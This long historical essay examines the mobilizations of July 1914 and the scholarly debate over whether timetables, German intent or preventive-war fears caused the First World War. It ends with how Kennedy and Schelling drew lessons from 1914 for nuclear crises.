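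In France the most visible measure was the deployment of the covering troops, five army corps and cavalry stationed near Germany to hold the frontier while the rest of the army took in its reservists. On 30 July the government sent them to their positions, but only units that could get there on foot or on horseback were to move, nobody was to call up reservists, and the troops had to stay about ten kilometres behind the border. The ministers wanted to prevent clashes between patrols and to show Britain that France was not the aggressor. According to notes of that day's cabinet meeting, which Trachtenberg cites, they meant to "let the Germans put themselves in the wrong". On 31 July the government let the covering troops use trains, and on 2 August it restored Joffre's freedom of movement at the border.

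The French withdrawal of ten kilometres was a rare measure that looked defensive to the other side, since an army about to attack would be unlikely to give up ground first. But it was weak evidence of what France would do in the following weeks, because Joffre planned to attack as soon as most of his fighting troops had assembled under the protection of the covering force.

Germany began its preparations later than Russia. The fleet sailed for home from Norway on the Kaiser's orders on 25 July, but the army took its first general measures on the 28th and 29th. Moltke and the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, wanted to go further, but Bethmann Hollweg held them back, partly because he wanted Russia to mobilize first. 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes a general pattern in the last days of the crisis of governments putting the appearance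 of a defensive war ahead of the benefits of a sudden strike. On 31 July, after news of Russia's general mobilization, Germany proclaimed a "state of imminent danger of war", which closed the frontier and sent troops to guard it. Germany mobilized the next day.

Germany was making offensive preparations that outsiders could not see. Moltke drafted the ultimatum to Belgium on 26 July, the day Russia's preparatory period began.

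### Guarding a bridge

Most of these steps served an attack as well as a defence. A platoon guarding a railway bridge stops saboteurs and keeps the line open for troop trains. Cavalry on the border can warn of an invasion or hide the preparations for one. A regiment that returns from its summer camp to its barracks may be marching away from the enemy, but the barracks are where its reservists will report.

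In their report of 28 July, German intelligence officers used the term *Grenzschutz* ("frontier protection") for troops on the border. The historian Ulrich Trumpener explains in *War Premeditated?* (1976) that it meant fairly weak advance units of the regular army, posted to cover the mobilization and first movements of the main force, which might then march in either direction. Russia's peacetime arrangements made its intentions even harder to judge. Its frontier guards belonged to the finance ministry, but they were well trained and would fight alongside the army in a war. Its cavalry was close to war strength all year round.

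Even trained observers in St Petersburg misread Russia's preparations. On 26 July the German military attaché, Major Bernhard von Eggeling, reported that Russia had ordered mobilization in the Kiev and Odessa districts, which it did not do until 29 July. The attaché of France, Russia's ally, sent the same mistaken report to Paris. That evening the Russian war minister, General Vladimir Sukhomlinov, gave Eggeling his word that the army had not called up a single reservist and that Russia would in no circumstances mobilize on the German front. Eggeling had no quick way to check the first statement, and the second proved false within four days.

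An open inspection might have helped, but Russia had good reason to refuse one, because it would have shown German officers how far the preparations had gone and how much remained to be done.

### What Berlin learned

Trumpener reconstructed day by day what the German army's intelligence service found out:

- 25 July: Major Walter Nicolai, the head of the service, alerted his officers in the border districts. The service also used "tension travellers", agents who crossed into Russia to look for military activity and came back to report.
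- 26 July: The general staff set up a board to assess the incoming reports.
- 27 July: The board's first daily summary repeated the error about Kiev and Odessa.
- 28 and 29 July: Further summaries followed, covering France as well as Russia.
- Night of 29–30 July: A traveller named Henoumont, just back from his second trip to Warsaw, said that he had seen many troop trains heading from Kiev towards the Austrian border. An agent in Ukraine reported that the 9th Infantry Division had left Poltava for Kiev.
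- 30 July: The fourth summary listed places where Russia had reportedly declared martial law, among them Kovno, Grodno, Riga and Vilna, all on the side of the empire facing Germany.

Russia had already ordered partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary by the time of Henoumont's report, so trains from Kiev were no surprise. Reports from the north worried Berlin more because they concerned districts where Russia had said it was not mobilizing.

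Nobody in the German border garrisons seems to have doubted that war was coming. On the morning of 30 July General Hermann von François, who commanded a corps in East Prussia, rode along the border and then sent his wife a coded telegram that the "music" was about to start. When the first signs of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin that night, the staff there were somewhat sceptical. Early on 31 July Moltke is said to have telephoned another corps headquarters in East Prussia and asked for one of the red posters announcing the Russian call-up. He needed proof before he could get a German mobilization order from the Kaiser.

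Much of Trumpener's evidence comes from an unpublished history by Friedrich Gempp, the intelligence officer at Königsberg in July 1914, who later ran the successor to his intelligence service. Gempp had reason to present his colleagues as well informed, but Trumpener checked his account against other documents, including daily summaries in the papers of the Württemberg war minister, and found it generally reliable. Trumpener concludes that the army knew far more about the Russian measures than the published diplomatic papers suggested, which makes its demands for countermeasures "perhaps a bit more understandable".

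Moltke used this information in the memorandum he wrote for Bethmann Hollweg on 28 July, which reached the chancellor the next day. He wrote that Austria-Hungary had mobilized eight corps, just enough to punish Serbia. Russia had prepared to mobilize twelve corps in the south at very short notice and was making similar preparations along the German border. If Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia, it would have to mobilize the rest of its army for protection against Russia. Austria-Hungary and Russia would then collide, and Germany would have to help its ally. Russia would call up its remaining districts, claim that Germany was attacking it, and bring in France.

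Moltke accused Russia of cleverly preparing its armies to advance within days of a mobilization order while assuring everyone that it was not yet mobilizing. He correctly described the southern districts as prepared, though the day before, his own intelligence board had reported them as mobilizing. His prediction of how the war would spread was also fairly accurate. But he did not mention that German mobilization would begin with an attack on a neutral country, which made Russia look like the only power whose preparations threatened anyone.

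### Each side's insurance

In July 1914 the security dilemma worked through the number of days each army needed.

Russia was the slowest of the three eastern powers to gather its full strength. Sergeev gives the Russian general staff's figures for 1913 as thirteen to fifteen days to mobilize, with troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan needing forty. The staff expected Germany to be ready against Russia in twelve days and Austria-Hungary in sixteen. Starting a few days early therefore looked like an inexpensive precaution. The regiments could return to their camps if the crisis passed, and Russia would lose less ground and could do more for Serbia and France if war came. Officials had put the cost for the western border at about 50 million roubles, a small sum compared with the cost of a war.

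The days Russia saved left Germany less time to defeat France. In 1906 German intelligence had estimated that Russia needed thirty days to mobilize, which gave Germany a lead of eighteen days if it needed twelve itself. The Russian estimate of 1911 was sixteen to eighteen days, which cut the lead to between four and six days, and the figures for 1913 cut it to between one and three. These estimates overstate Russia's speed, because its first attack would use only part of its army. Even so, Germany could not tell how many days Russia had saved between 26 and 31 July, and it had little margin for error.

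German generals asked for countermeasures, and Bethmann Hollweg warned Russia again on 29 July that further steps would force Germany to mobilize. He meant to make Russia stop, but the Russians took the warning as a sign that Germany would fight whatever they did, which strengthened the case for hurrying. The next day they persuaded the Tsar to order general mobilization. Meanwhile, Germany's precautions gave France a reason to move its covering troops, and German intelligence officers reported the French measures to Berlin.

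All the powers could have stood on alert for weeks if none of their plans had required an early attack. Preparations would have made Russia and France safer, and Germany could have responded by manning its eastern fortresses. With a head start, Russia might then have taken part of East Prussia, a serious loss but one Germany could reverse, as the battle of Tannenberg soon showed. Moltke's plan left Germany without that option, so its best protection against a Russian head start was to begin the war before the head start grew.

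Russia's secrecy made matters worse. A government that wants to deter an enemy has to let the enemy see its preparations, but Russia let Germany see just enough to cause alarm. Some German diplomats did not take the Russian measures seriously. On 18 July Arthur Zimmermann, a senior Foreign Office official, was counting on Russia to bluff, and as late as 30 July a Bavarian diplomat reported that Bethmann Hollweg was still unsure whether Russia was bluffing. The general staff, meanwhile, read the same news as preparation for war.

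### Escalation or precaution?

The historian Christopher Clark argues in *The Sleepwalkers* that Russia's decisions of 24 and 25 July "greatly increased the likelihood of a general European war" (quoted by Trachtenberg). The timing supports him. When the Tsar approved the measures on 25 July, Serbia had not yet answered the ultimatum and Austria-Hungary had not yet mobilized. Nobody had threatened Russia itself, yet its preparations extended to the German border. Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, finds that recent research generally portrays Russian foreign policy as more assertive than older accounts did, though Germany remains central to any explanation.

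Other historians see Russia's preparations as a reasonable precaution. The German historian Fritz Fischer thought it natural for Russia to prepare when Germany and Austria-Hungary were about to crush Serbia. On 24 July Serbia's regent had appealed to the Tsar for help and told him that Austro-Hungarian troops were gathering on the border. Russian leaders were also less confident than they sounded. Sukhomlinov took a hard line in official meetings but let Sazonov know through informal channels how weak the army was.

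The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, points to the winter of 1912–13. Russia and Austria-Hungary kept forces at high readiness on their common border for months, but Germany did not mobilize and urged Austria-Hungary to hold back. Copeland argues that since similar Russian measures caused no war in 1913, the difference in 1914 was that Germany wanted a war and needed Russia to mobilize first. The comparison seriously weakens any account that blames the Russian measures alone. But the German army had dropped its eastern plan in the meantime, so its officers had more to fear from a Russian head start in July 1914 than in the earlier crisis.

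The most damaging testimony against Russia came from Dobrorolsky, one of its own officers. He wrote that after the meeting of 24 July "the war was already a decided thing", and that the telegrams between the two governments were only "the staging for an historical drama". Frantz noted that Dobrorolsky had worked in the mobilization department since 1910 and was Yanushkevich's chief adviser on mobilization during the crisis. Dobrorolsky's memoir first came out in Belgrade in 1921, then in Berlin in 1922 and in French in 1923, and was republished in Russian in 2023. He later remarked that people had seized on his testimony at once.

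Trachtenberg calls Dobrorolsky's view "perhaps too extreme", but he agrees with Clark that the decisions were enormously important and compares them to sharply raising the stakes at poker. He also notes that on 27 July Sazonov spoke to the German ambassador of building "a golden bridge for Austria". Sazonov may have been trying to gain time, since he told the Russian ambassador in Paris at about the same time that he would reject any pressure for moderation. Trachtenberg thinks negotiations could still have tested what Sazonov meant.

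Dobrorolsky's position let him see the army's preparations more clearly than the Tsar's intentions. Nicholas stopped the general mobilization on the evening of 29 July, which he would hardly have done if he had decided on war five days earlier. Dobrorolsky wrote that Russia could have avoided war that summer if men like Dmitry Milyutin and Nikolai Obruchev, who had led the army a generation earlier, had still been in charge.

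## Did the mobilization timetables cause the war?

*War by Timetable* (1969), by the British historian A.J.P. Taylor, makes the best-known case that the timetables caused the war. In Taylor's view, no government set out to fight a general war in 1914. Each regarded mobilization as a threat that would make the other side back down, as earlier threats had. But staff officers had planned the movement of millions of men train by train, and they could not change one part without disrupting the rest. Russia found that it could not threaten only Austria-Hungary, and Germany could not mobilize without attacking France through Belgium. So one threat set off the next until the armies were fighting.

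Earlier writers had also blamed the war on something besides the politicians. David Lloyd George, Britain's wartime prime minister, wrote in his memoirs that the nations "slithered over the brink". In *The Guns of August* (1962), Tuchman wrote that the heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules" dragged them forward. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg remarks that such claims always had a certain appeal because they cleared the political leaders of every country of blame.

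Taylor is right only if a settlement was within reach at the end of July and the mobilizations ended that chance when nobody had decided to fight.

### The diplomacy of 29 to 31 July

Zagare notes that on 27 July the German foreign minister, Jagow, told the French and British ambassadors that Germany would mobilize only if Russia mobilized against Germany as well as Austria-Hungary. Sazonov therefore had some reason to think a partial mobilization was safe.

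Berlin still hoped that Austria-Hungary could fight Serbia without anyone else joining in, a policy German diplomats called "localization". On 29 July Russia's partial mobilization and Grey's warning that Britain would probably fight undermined that hope. But Grey also told the German ambassador that if Austria-Hungary accepted mediation, he could obtain "every possible satisfaction" for it. Serbia would be punished with Russia's consent, and Austria-Hungary would avoid a humiliating retreat.

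Early on 30 July Bethmann Hollweg demanded a settlement from Vienna in harsh terms. He wrote that Germany must refuse to let Vienna drag it "wantonly and without regard to our advice" into a world conflagration. But his government had promised its ally full support on 5 July and had since urged it to act quickly.

Vienna had several ways to stop escalating. Grey had proposed on 24 July that Britain, Germany, France and Italy mediate. The Kaiser had suggested a "Halt in Belgrade", in which Austria-Hungary would occupy the city only until Serbia carried out its promises. Bethmann Hollweg had also hinted strongly that Vienna should talk to St Petersburg directly. Austria-Hungary used none of these options and decided to mobilize against Russia too. Railway timetables do not explain that choice, because Conrad's trains were still running south to Serbia and his plan allowed him until 1 August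 to find out what Russia would do.

On 31 July Grey went further. He offered to support any reasonable German proposal and to tell France and Russia that, if they rejected it, Britain would have "nothing more to do with the consequences". France wanted Britain's support most of all, so this was a serious threat. But Luigi Albertini, an Italian newspaper editor who wrote a three-volume study of the crisis, thought that Grey had probably not drafted the message when Berlin learned of Russia's general mobilization that morning. He blamed Grey for being six or seven days late. That afternoon Germany sent Russia a twelve-hour ultimatum, and the next day it declared war.

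This sequence fits Taylor's thesis fairly well. Germany had begun to press its ally and Britain its friends, and then Russia mobilized, which put Germany under time pressure because of its war plan. Trachtenberg concedes that the argument is "largely correct", but he objects to treating the mobilizations as an outside force that interrupted a diplomatic process already under way, because the military steps had started that process.

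Until 29 July the German government let mediation proposals lapse because it thought Russia was bluffing. Russia's partial mobilization convinced Bethmann Hollweg that it might not be. Grey, too, spoke plainly only when a continental war looked likely. If Russia had made no military preparations, the diplomats would have had more time but far less reason to use it. Economists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that a supposed outside cause is partly a product of the process it is meant to explain.

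Military preparations can also make the other side more willing to fight. Once Berlin saw that Russia would go to war over Serbia, it could conclude that it should settle, or that such a hostile Russia would be stronger and harder to face in a few years. Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann Hollweg felt both pressures on the night of 29–30 July, and that the outcome could easily have been different. He regrets that the Russians moved too fast militarily, the British moved too slowly diplomatically, and the Germans showed no real interest in a settlement until the very end.

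It is also unclear what terms the diplomats would have agreed on. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little thought any government gave to them. In his offer of 29 July, Grey assumed that Russia would let Serbia submit to Austria-Hungary's wishes. Two days earlier, Sazonov had told the German ambassador that Serbia could have its "deserved lesson" as long as it kept its sovereign rights. Nobody had worked out how to punish Serbia while preserving those rights. A few more days might have been enough to reach an agreement, but the great powers would still have had to begin the hardest part of the negotiation.

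### What the leaders knew

Taylor argued that the politicians did not understand what mobilization would lead to. Whether this is true of Germany depends partly on a remark Bethmann Hollweg made to the Prussian ministers on 30 July.

The historian Fritz Fischer quoted the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, as saying that Russia's mobilization measures could not be compared with those of the western European powers, and that Russia did not want war. Fischer took this as an admission that even general mobilization in Russia left room for talks. If so, Germany did not have to attack when it did, and the Russian mobilization was only a pretext. Other historians, including Volker Berghahn and Niall Ferguson, relied on the same passage.

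Trachtenberg checked the minutes and found that Fischer had misread them. Bethmann Hollweg was reporting the Russian explanation of the partial mobilization, almost word for word as Sazonov had given it to the German ambassador the day before, and then disputed it. He could not have been discussing the general mobilization, because Berlin did not hear of it until the next morning.

Fischer's own book contains better evidence of what the chancellor thought. About a week earlier, Bethmann Hollweg had said that if Russia mobilized in anger before any negotiations, Germany could hardly go on talking, because it would have to strike at once to have any chance of winning. He did not yet know about the planned attack on Liège, but he understood that a Russian general mobilization meant war. He supported Austria-Hungary anyway. According to Zagare, leaders in St Petersburg also generally understood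 that their general mobilization meant war.

This rules out the version of Taylor's thesis in which the timetables surprised everyone, but not a weaker one in which leaders knew about the deadline, expected the other side to back down before they reached it, and had too little time left when the other side didn't.

### Fischer and the "war council"

Fischer made the strongest case that Germany wanted the war. He was among the first to work extensively through the German archives, which the Allies had captured in 1945 and returned in the 1950s. In his first book on the subject (1961), he assigned Germany a considerable part of the responsibility for the war, and in *War of Illusions* (1969) he assigned it the main part. He argued that the government wanted to fight France and Russia while it could still win, and used the murders in Sarajevo as its opportunity. On this view, the order of the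 mobilizations mattered mainly for propaganda, because Germany waited for Russia to mobilize first so that its own people would believe they were defending themselves.

A central piece of evidence is a meeting on 8 December 1912, which historians often call the "war council". The Kaiser summoned his top generals and admirals after Britain warned that it would not let Germany crush France. *Beginning the Great War* (Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, 2014), a discussion between John Röhl and three other scholars, includes an account of the meeting by Röhl, who discovered the diary entry that describes it. Moltke wanted war, "the sooner the better". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for a delay of a year and a half. The navy was then widening the Kiel Canal for its largest battleships, and it finished in the summer of 1914. Röhl believes that the same leaders went on to carry out a careful but badly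 miscalculated plan.

There is little evidence that anyone followed a plan between the war council and 1914, although the dates fit neatly. Thomas Otte, in the same discussion, points out that Bethmann Hollweg did not attend the council and made fun of it. Germany made no systematic preparations for war afterwards, a finding Otte credits partly to Stevenson, and it did not coordinate with Austria-Hungary. In Otte's view, the Germans miscalculated in 1914 because they had no plan. Röhl replies with a document he had just found, which shows Bethmann Hollweg telling the south German prime ministers ten days before the council that mobilization was possible. But the chancellor also told them that he wished to avoid war for as long as he could with honour. Fischer himself later denied having said that the council planned the war, although his 1969 book refers to a decision for war that had "already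 been made".

Trachtenberg found other documents that did not support the conclusions Fischer drew from them. Fischer cited a memorandum of 14 December 1912 to show that Bethmann Hollweg wanted to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. But in it Bethmann called the army's and navy's new proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first sight and insisted that the public hear nothing of them. Fischer also paraphrased a letter from Jagow as an argument for fighting Russia at once, but Jagow had argued that the Serbian war could stay local because Russia was not ready.

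The historian Stephen Schuker, replying in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, thinks Trachtenberg makes too much of small exaggerations. Fischer worked through a huge number of papers in a few years, with poor copying facilities, some of it in East German archives. The English editions cut his books by a third, so some of the faults may lie in the abridgement or translation. Schuker finds Fischer's readings of the documents usually convincing. Schuker's defence works for a loose paraphrase but less well for the remark of 30 July, because the minutes had been in print since 1919 and the mistake reversed their meaning.

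Both sides also quote witnesses on the mood in Berlin. A Bavarian officer saw "beaming faces everywhere" at the war ministry on 31 July. But on 30 July Bethmann Hollweg had told the ministers that control had been lost and the stone had started rolling, and Moltke wept that night as he predicted a world war, according to his adjutant. In Paris, the Russian military attaché reported "unconcealed joy" in the French general staff on 30 July. Officers who expect war may well be glad to fight it on good terms, so their mood is weak evidence of who caused it.

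### Preventive war

Much of Fischer's argument has lost support, including his claim that German elites wanted war to escape their troubles at home. But most scholars accept that fear of Russia's future strength influenced German policy. Bethmann Hollweg said in 1918 that the war had been "in a certain sense" preventive, because the army had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

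The political scientist Jack Levy lists the reasons for this fear in a discussion with colleagues. Russia's "Great Programme" of army reform was to make its army 40 per cent larger by 1917. New railways in Russian Poland were shortening its mobilization. The Balkan Wars of 1912–13 had strengthened Serbia, so Austria-Hungary had to keep more troops away from the Russian front. Germany could hardly respond by outspending its rivals. Ferguson puts its military spending on the eve of the war at only 3.5 per cent of national income, which he attributes to its political institutions. The war ministry rejected Moltke's last request for more troops because of the cost. Levy thinks Moltke then saw war as the only option, though he finds the cases of the Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg more complicated.

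Levy had earlier written about how the routines of military organizations can help cause wars. A routine is a set of steps that an organization has rehearsed and can carry out quickly, and an army's mobilization plan is an extreme example. In this discussion, however, he gives most weight to Russia's growing power, which he sees as Germany's reason for preventive war. He treats the Russian measures of late July as an additional pressure that also gave Germany a reason for pre-emptive war.

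Railways had a part in both motives. On 6 July, the day after Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary, Bethmann Hollweg's secretary Kurt Riezler wrote in his diary that the extension of Russia's strategic railways into Poland would make Germany's position "untenable". Nobody had mobilized, and Vienna had not yet written its ultimatum. The chancellor was worried about lines that Russia would finish in three years. The railway race, as Stevenson calls it, therefore influenced the decision to take risks, and the timetables became important only after the governments had taken those risks.

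Trachtenberg argues that preventive thinking was not unique to Germany. General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, thought early in 1913 that France had a good opportunity for war, and wrote in late July 1914 that it would never find a better one strategically. The Russian war minister, Sukhomlinov, reportedly told Kokovtsov in November 1912 that war was unavoidable and that Russia would benefit from starting it soon. On 6 August 1914 Poincaré feared that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation, because peace would leave Germany as strong as ever.

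These cases are weaker than they look. Castelnau privately thought that the French army would be better prepared a year later. Sukhomlinov's private warnings about Russia's weakness contradict his public confidence. Poincaré's remark shows how he wanted the war to end, but he made it after German troops had invaded Belgium, so it doesn't show whether he had wanted war. Schuker adds that in France and Russia such ideas were largely confined to soldiers, who had little political power. He also denies that Germany faced a real threat, since its leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis disagrees, writing that German fears about a rearmed Russia do not look unreasonable to a scholar of international relations, even if Germany could have found better ways to deal with them.

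### Copeland's ranking of outcomes

Copeland accepts Trachtenberg's argument that the timetables did not cause the war. He agrees that negotiations were still going on in the last days of July and that leaders could have chosen to settle. But he draws the harsher conclusion that German leaders did not want a settlement. To make the disagreement precise, he asks how each government would have ranked the possible outcomes.

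| Rank | Germany, as Copeland reads Trachtenberg | Germany, according to Copeland | France, according to Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | local war in the Balkans | continental war with allies | existing peace |
| 2 | negotiated peace | local war in the Balkans | negotiated peace |
| 3 | existing peace | negotiated peace | continental war with allies |
| 4 | continental war with allies | existing peace | continental war without allies |
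| 5 | continental war without allies | continental war without allies | |

Political scientists call the first ranking a "chicken" preference, after the contest in which two drivers drive at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both would rather swerve than crash. The second is a "deadlock" preference, because the government would rather fight than accept anything the other side could plausibly offer. A crisis between two governments with chicken preferences can end in war through misjudgment. If one of them has deadlock preferences, better timing or clearer messages will not prevent war.

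Copeland also thinks Trachtenberg uses "preventive war" too loosely. For Copeland, the term applies only when a government could have kept the peace but starts a war because it is declining, not when it expects an attack and prefers to meet it with allies. He argues that France and Russia had no such motive, because they would have gained strength with every year of peace until at least 1917.

Some of Copeland's evidence comes from the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, when Germany held Austria-Hungary back. In February 1913 Moltke wrote to Conrad that a European war must come sooner or later, but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs". Copeland reads this as a request to postpone the war. On the same day, Bethmann Hollweg wrote to Berchtold that using force would be a grave error when there was a prospect of settling the conflict on better terms. Bethmann Hollweg's letter could reflect a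 wish either to avoid war or to delay it.

Copeland's other main evidence is Germany's declaration of war on Russia on 1 August. The ultimatum the day before had threatened only mobilization, although the government was already preparing the declaration. Germany did not expect fighting with Russia to begin for weeks and had no military reason to declare war so early. Copeland concludes that Berlin wanted to prevent Austria-Hungary and Russia from reaching a last-minute agreement. He cites Moltke's outburst when the Kaiser tried to halt the western advance that day: "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well."

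Moltke's words are good evidence of what he wanted, though he may have spoken out of bitterness, having just seen the Kaiser throw out a year's work. They are weaker evidence of what Bethmann Hollweg wanted. The German government may have declared war on Russia early because of its war plan, not because it feared peace. The plan required troops to enter Luxembourg and Belgium within days, and the government needed a war with Russia to justify the march. Copeland's case is also hard to reconcile with the telegram to Vienna on 30 July. If Bethmann Hollweg preferred a continental war to every other outcome, he had no need to threaten in a private message to abandon his ally, unless he was already preparing a record to show that others were to blame.

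### Shared responsibility and misjudgment

Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility more widely. He stresses Serbia's ambitions in Austro-Hungarian territory, Russia's support for them and France's readiness to back Russia in the Balkans. On 26 July, for example, the Serbian minister in St Petersburg called the crisis a "splendid opportunity" to unite all Serbs and hoped that Austria-Hungary would attack. Clark also finds that governments on both sides tried to make the other side look like the aggressor, so a German wish to appear innocent proves little by itself. The recent research that Williamson surveys supports a similar view.

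Trachtenberg admires Clark's book but doubts its claim that leaders were trapped in stories they told about themselves. He also notes that Clark leaves out the telegram to Vienna on 30 July. That is a serious omission in a book about shared responsibility, because the telegram is the clearest sign that Germany tried to turn back.

Zagare's explanation of the war, a two-player game, requires neither a German plot nor a timetable. One player, representing Austria-Hungary and Germany, can accept the existing situation or challenge it. If challenged, the other, representing Russia and France, can give in, respond in kind or escalate. After a response in kind, the first player can stop at a limited conflict or escalate, and if it escalates, the second player must give in or fight an all-out war. The Austro-Hungarian attack on Serbia was the challenge and Russia's partial mobilization was the response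 in kind, after which Austria-Hungary could have stopped at a limited conflict.

Zagare concludes that Austria-Hungary went on because it still believed Russia would give way. By then Berlin thought Russian intervention was much more likely, but it could no longer control Austria-Hungary. He calls the war unintended but not accidental. In his game, the players take turns and lose nothing by thinking for another day. The game therefore shows that a war like this could begin without time pressure, but not how much that pressure added in 1914.

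### Two counterfactuals

Two imagined changes to 1914 help distinguish these accounts. In one, Russia keeps its partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary but delays general mobilization by a week. In the other, Germany still has an up-to-date plan for sending most of its army east. The predictions below are inferences from each scholar's argument.

| | Russia delays general mobilization | Germany keeps its eastern plan |
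|---|---|---|
| Taylor | talks continue, and the war probably stays local | Germany fights Russia alone, or not at all |
| Trachtenberg | more time for talks, with some of the pressure to settle removed | Britain probably stays out, and France finds it harder to join |
| Copeland | Germany blocks a settlement and waits for Russia to move | Germany still seeks a war with Russia |
| Levy | less reason for pre-emptive war, same reason for preventive war | same fear of Russia, with less need to attack France first |
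| Zagare | Austria-Hungary becomes surer that Russia will give way | little changes, because Vienna makes the key decision |

A week's delay would have removed the time pressure on Germany only if Russia had also dropped its earlier preparations along the German border. Moltke was complaining about those on 28 July, before Russia had ordered any mobilization. Had Russia dropped them, Bethmann Hollweg would still have known that it was mobilizing against Austria-Hungary, the news that had changed his mind, and his generals would have had a weaker case for haste. Taylor and Trachtenberg would both expect talks to continue under these conditions, which are the best for peace that the evidence allows. But Vienna had already ignored one demand from Berlin. Peace would have depended on whether Bethmann Hollweg was willing to tell Austria-Hungary that it would have to fight Russia without Germany,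 and nobody can be sure that he was.

A slower Russian army would be a less useful test. If Russia had still needed thirty days to mobilize, as German intelligence had estimated in 1906, Germany could have waited for a week or more of diplomacy, but its leaders would also have been less afraid of the future. Taylor and Levy would therefore both predict a lower risk of war, so we could not use this case to tell which of them was right. Copeland would expect a smaller difference, since in his account Germany also feared the long-term growth of Russia, which had three times Germany's population and a much larger territory.

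The eastern plan would probably have changed the war more. Trachtenberg thinks that staying on the defensive in the west was the sensible policy for Germany, and that a child could see the problem with the plan it chose. The British prime minister, H.H. Asquith, assured the Germans at the last minute that Britain would stay out if they stayed on the defensive in the west and fought only in the east. Without a German invasion, Poincaré would have had trouble persuading the French to fight for Serbia. Germany would also have had less need to hurry, because it would not have been trying to defeat France before Russia was ready.

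France might have fought anyway. It had promised Russia an early attack, its generals were confident, and Poincaré had told the Russian ambassador in 1912 that he was not afraid of starting a war in certain circumstances. Germany would then have fought on two fronts, but France would have been attacking a short, fortified border and no German soldier would have entered Belgium. Britain would have had much less reason to fight, though Austria-Hungary's quarrels with Serbia and Russia would have remained unsettled.

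## How did 1914 become a lesson for nuclear and cyber crises?

People began using the mobilizations of 1914 as a warning long before historians had finished arguing about them. The version that reached the most people came from Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, published in 1962, seven years before Taylor's *War by Timetable*. Tuchman says little about the diplomacy of July. After chapters on the war plans, her account of the outbreak opens in Berlin on 1 August, the day the Kaiser quarrelled with Moltke. By then most of the chances for a settlement had passed, so readers who knew the crisis mainly from her book saw plans already in motion and statesmen who could not stop them.

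### Kennedy and the missile crisis

President John F. Kennedy read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* shortly before October 1962, when American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He debated the options in secret with about fifteen advisers for five or six days, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine.

His brother Robert Kennedy (1969), in *Thirteen Days*, describes a conversation about Tuchman the next evening. The president said that the governments of 1914 had seemed to tumble into war through stupidity, misunderstandings and personal complexes, and that the great danger in Cuba was also a miscalculation. On the last Saturday of the crisis, he said he did not want anyone to write a similar book about him called "The Missiles of October", though Robert Kennedy dates this remark to 26 October, a Friday.

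The White House tapes show that the memoir is not an accurate record of the meetings, according to Open Road Media's page on the historian Sheldon Stern's book *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*. An article on History News Network calls the memoir's version of the meetings largely fictional. The article also repeats a story that Kenneth O'Donnell, the president's aide, read an early draft and said he had thought Robert's brother was president during the crisis. Robert, who was about to run for the Senate, supposedly replied that he was the one running for office.

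But Robert Kennedy places the remarks about Tuchman in private conversations, and other witnesses support his account. General Maxwell Taylor, the president's chief military adviser, recalled that John Kennedy often quoted her book as evidence that generals tend to offer a single plan, leaving politicians to choose between that plan and doing nothing. The Library of America quotes Taylor's memoir and the biography by Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter. Sorensen remembered a story the president liked, in which a former German chancellor asks Bethmann Hollweg how the war happened and he replies, "Ah, if only one knew." In fact, Bethmann Hollweg had understood that a Russian general mobilization would mean war.

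Taylor's memory and Robert Kennedy's point to different lessons. One is that governments that misjudge each other need better communication, and the other is that governments whose generals have only one plan need more plans. President Kennedy (1962) gave the first lesson in *Television and Radio Interview*, a conversation with three reporters that December. He said the First World War had come through "a series of misjudgments of the intentions of others", and listed it with Hitler's invasion of Poland and the Korean War. He did not mention railways or timetables.

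President Kennedy said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first twenty-four hours of the Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy agreed, and added that, "perhaps surprisingly", leaders have enough time to deliberate in most great crises. In Robert Kennedy's account, the British ambassador suggested moving the blockade line closer to Cuba to give the Soviets longer to think, and the president moved it from 800 miles to 500.

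It is hard to say how much Tuchman's book changed any of these decisions. The president's speech of 22 October drew the opposite lesson from the 1930s, that unchecked aggression leads to war. When most of his advisers favoured an air strike, Robert Kennedy passed him a note comparing the plan to Pearl Harbor. The brothers used the 1930s to justify acting, Pearl Harbor to argue against a surprise attack, and, later, 1914 to argue for caution.

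### Schelling and the premium on haste

The economist Thomas Schelling drew a more general lesson about weapons in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints long passages from it. Schelling wrote that railways and army reserves had meshed into a machine that was hard and dangerous to stop. A country prepared for war by the same steps it would take to start one, so its preparations looked like an attack to its neighbours. He thought the worst confrontation was one in which each side expected to win if it moved first and to lose if it was slow.

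He asked readers to imagine that a hundred miles of rough water had separated every country in Europe from its most worrying enemy. An invader would have had to ship its troops and supplies, while the defender could have sunk the ships and moved its own army by rail. Even a government that wanted war would then have preferred the other side to start it.

The following calculation, which is not Schelling's, illustrates the premium on haste. Suppose a government expects to lose 60 if it strikes first, 100 if the enemy does, and nothing if neither attacks. If the chance of an enemy attack is *p*, the expected loss from waiting is 100 × *p*, so striking looks better once *p* exceeds 60 per cent. If striking first reduces the loss by only 5, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. On Schelling's islands the attacker would lose more than the defender, so fear alone could never justify an attack. The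 enemy can make the same calculation, and a government that knows this has reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

Schelling applied this reasoning to nuclear bombers. They could take off on warning and head for their targets, but if the president recalled them, they would land low on fuel, with tired crews, and be more vulnerable than before. Missiles with refrigerated liquid fuel had a similar problem, because crews needed up to an hour to fill them and could not keep them ready indefinitely. In both cases, preparing for war would give leaders a reason to start it before their forces became less ready.

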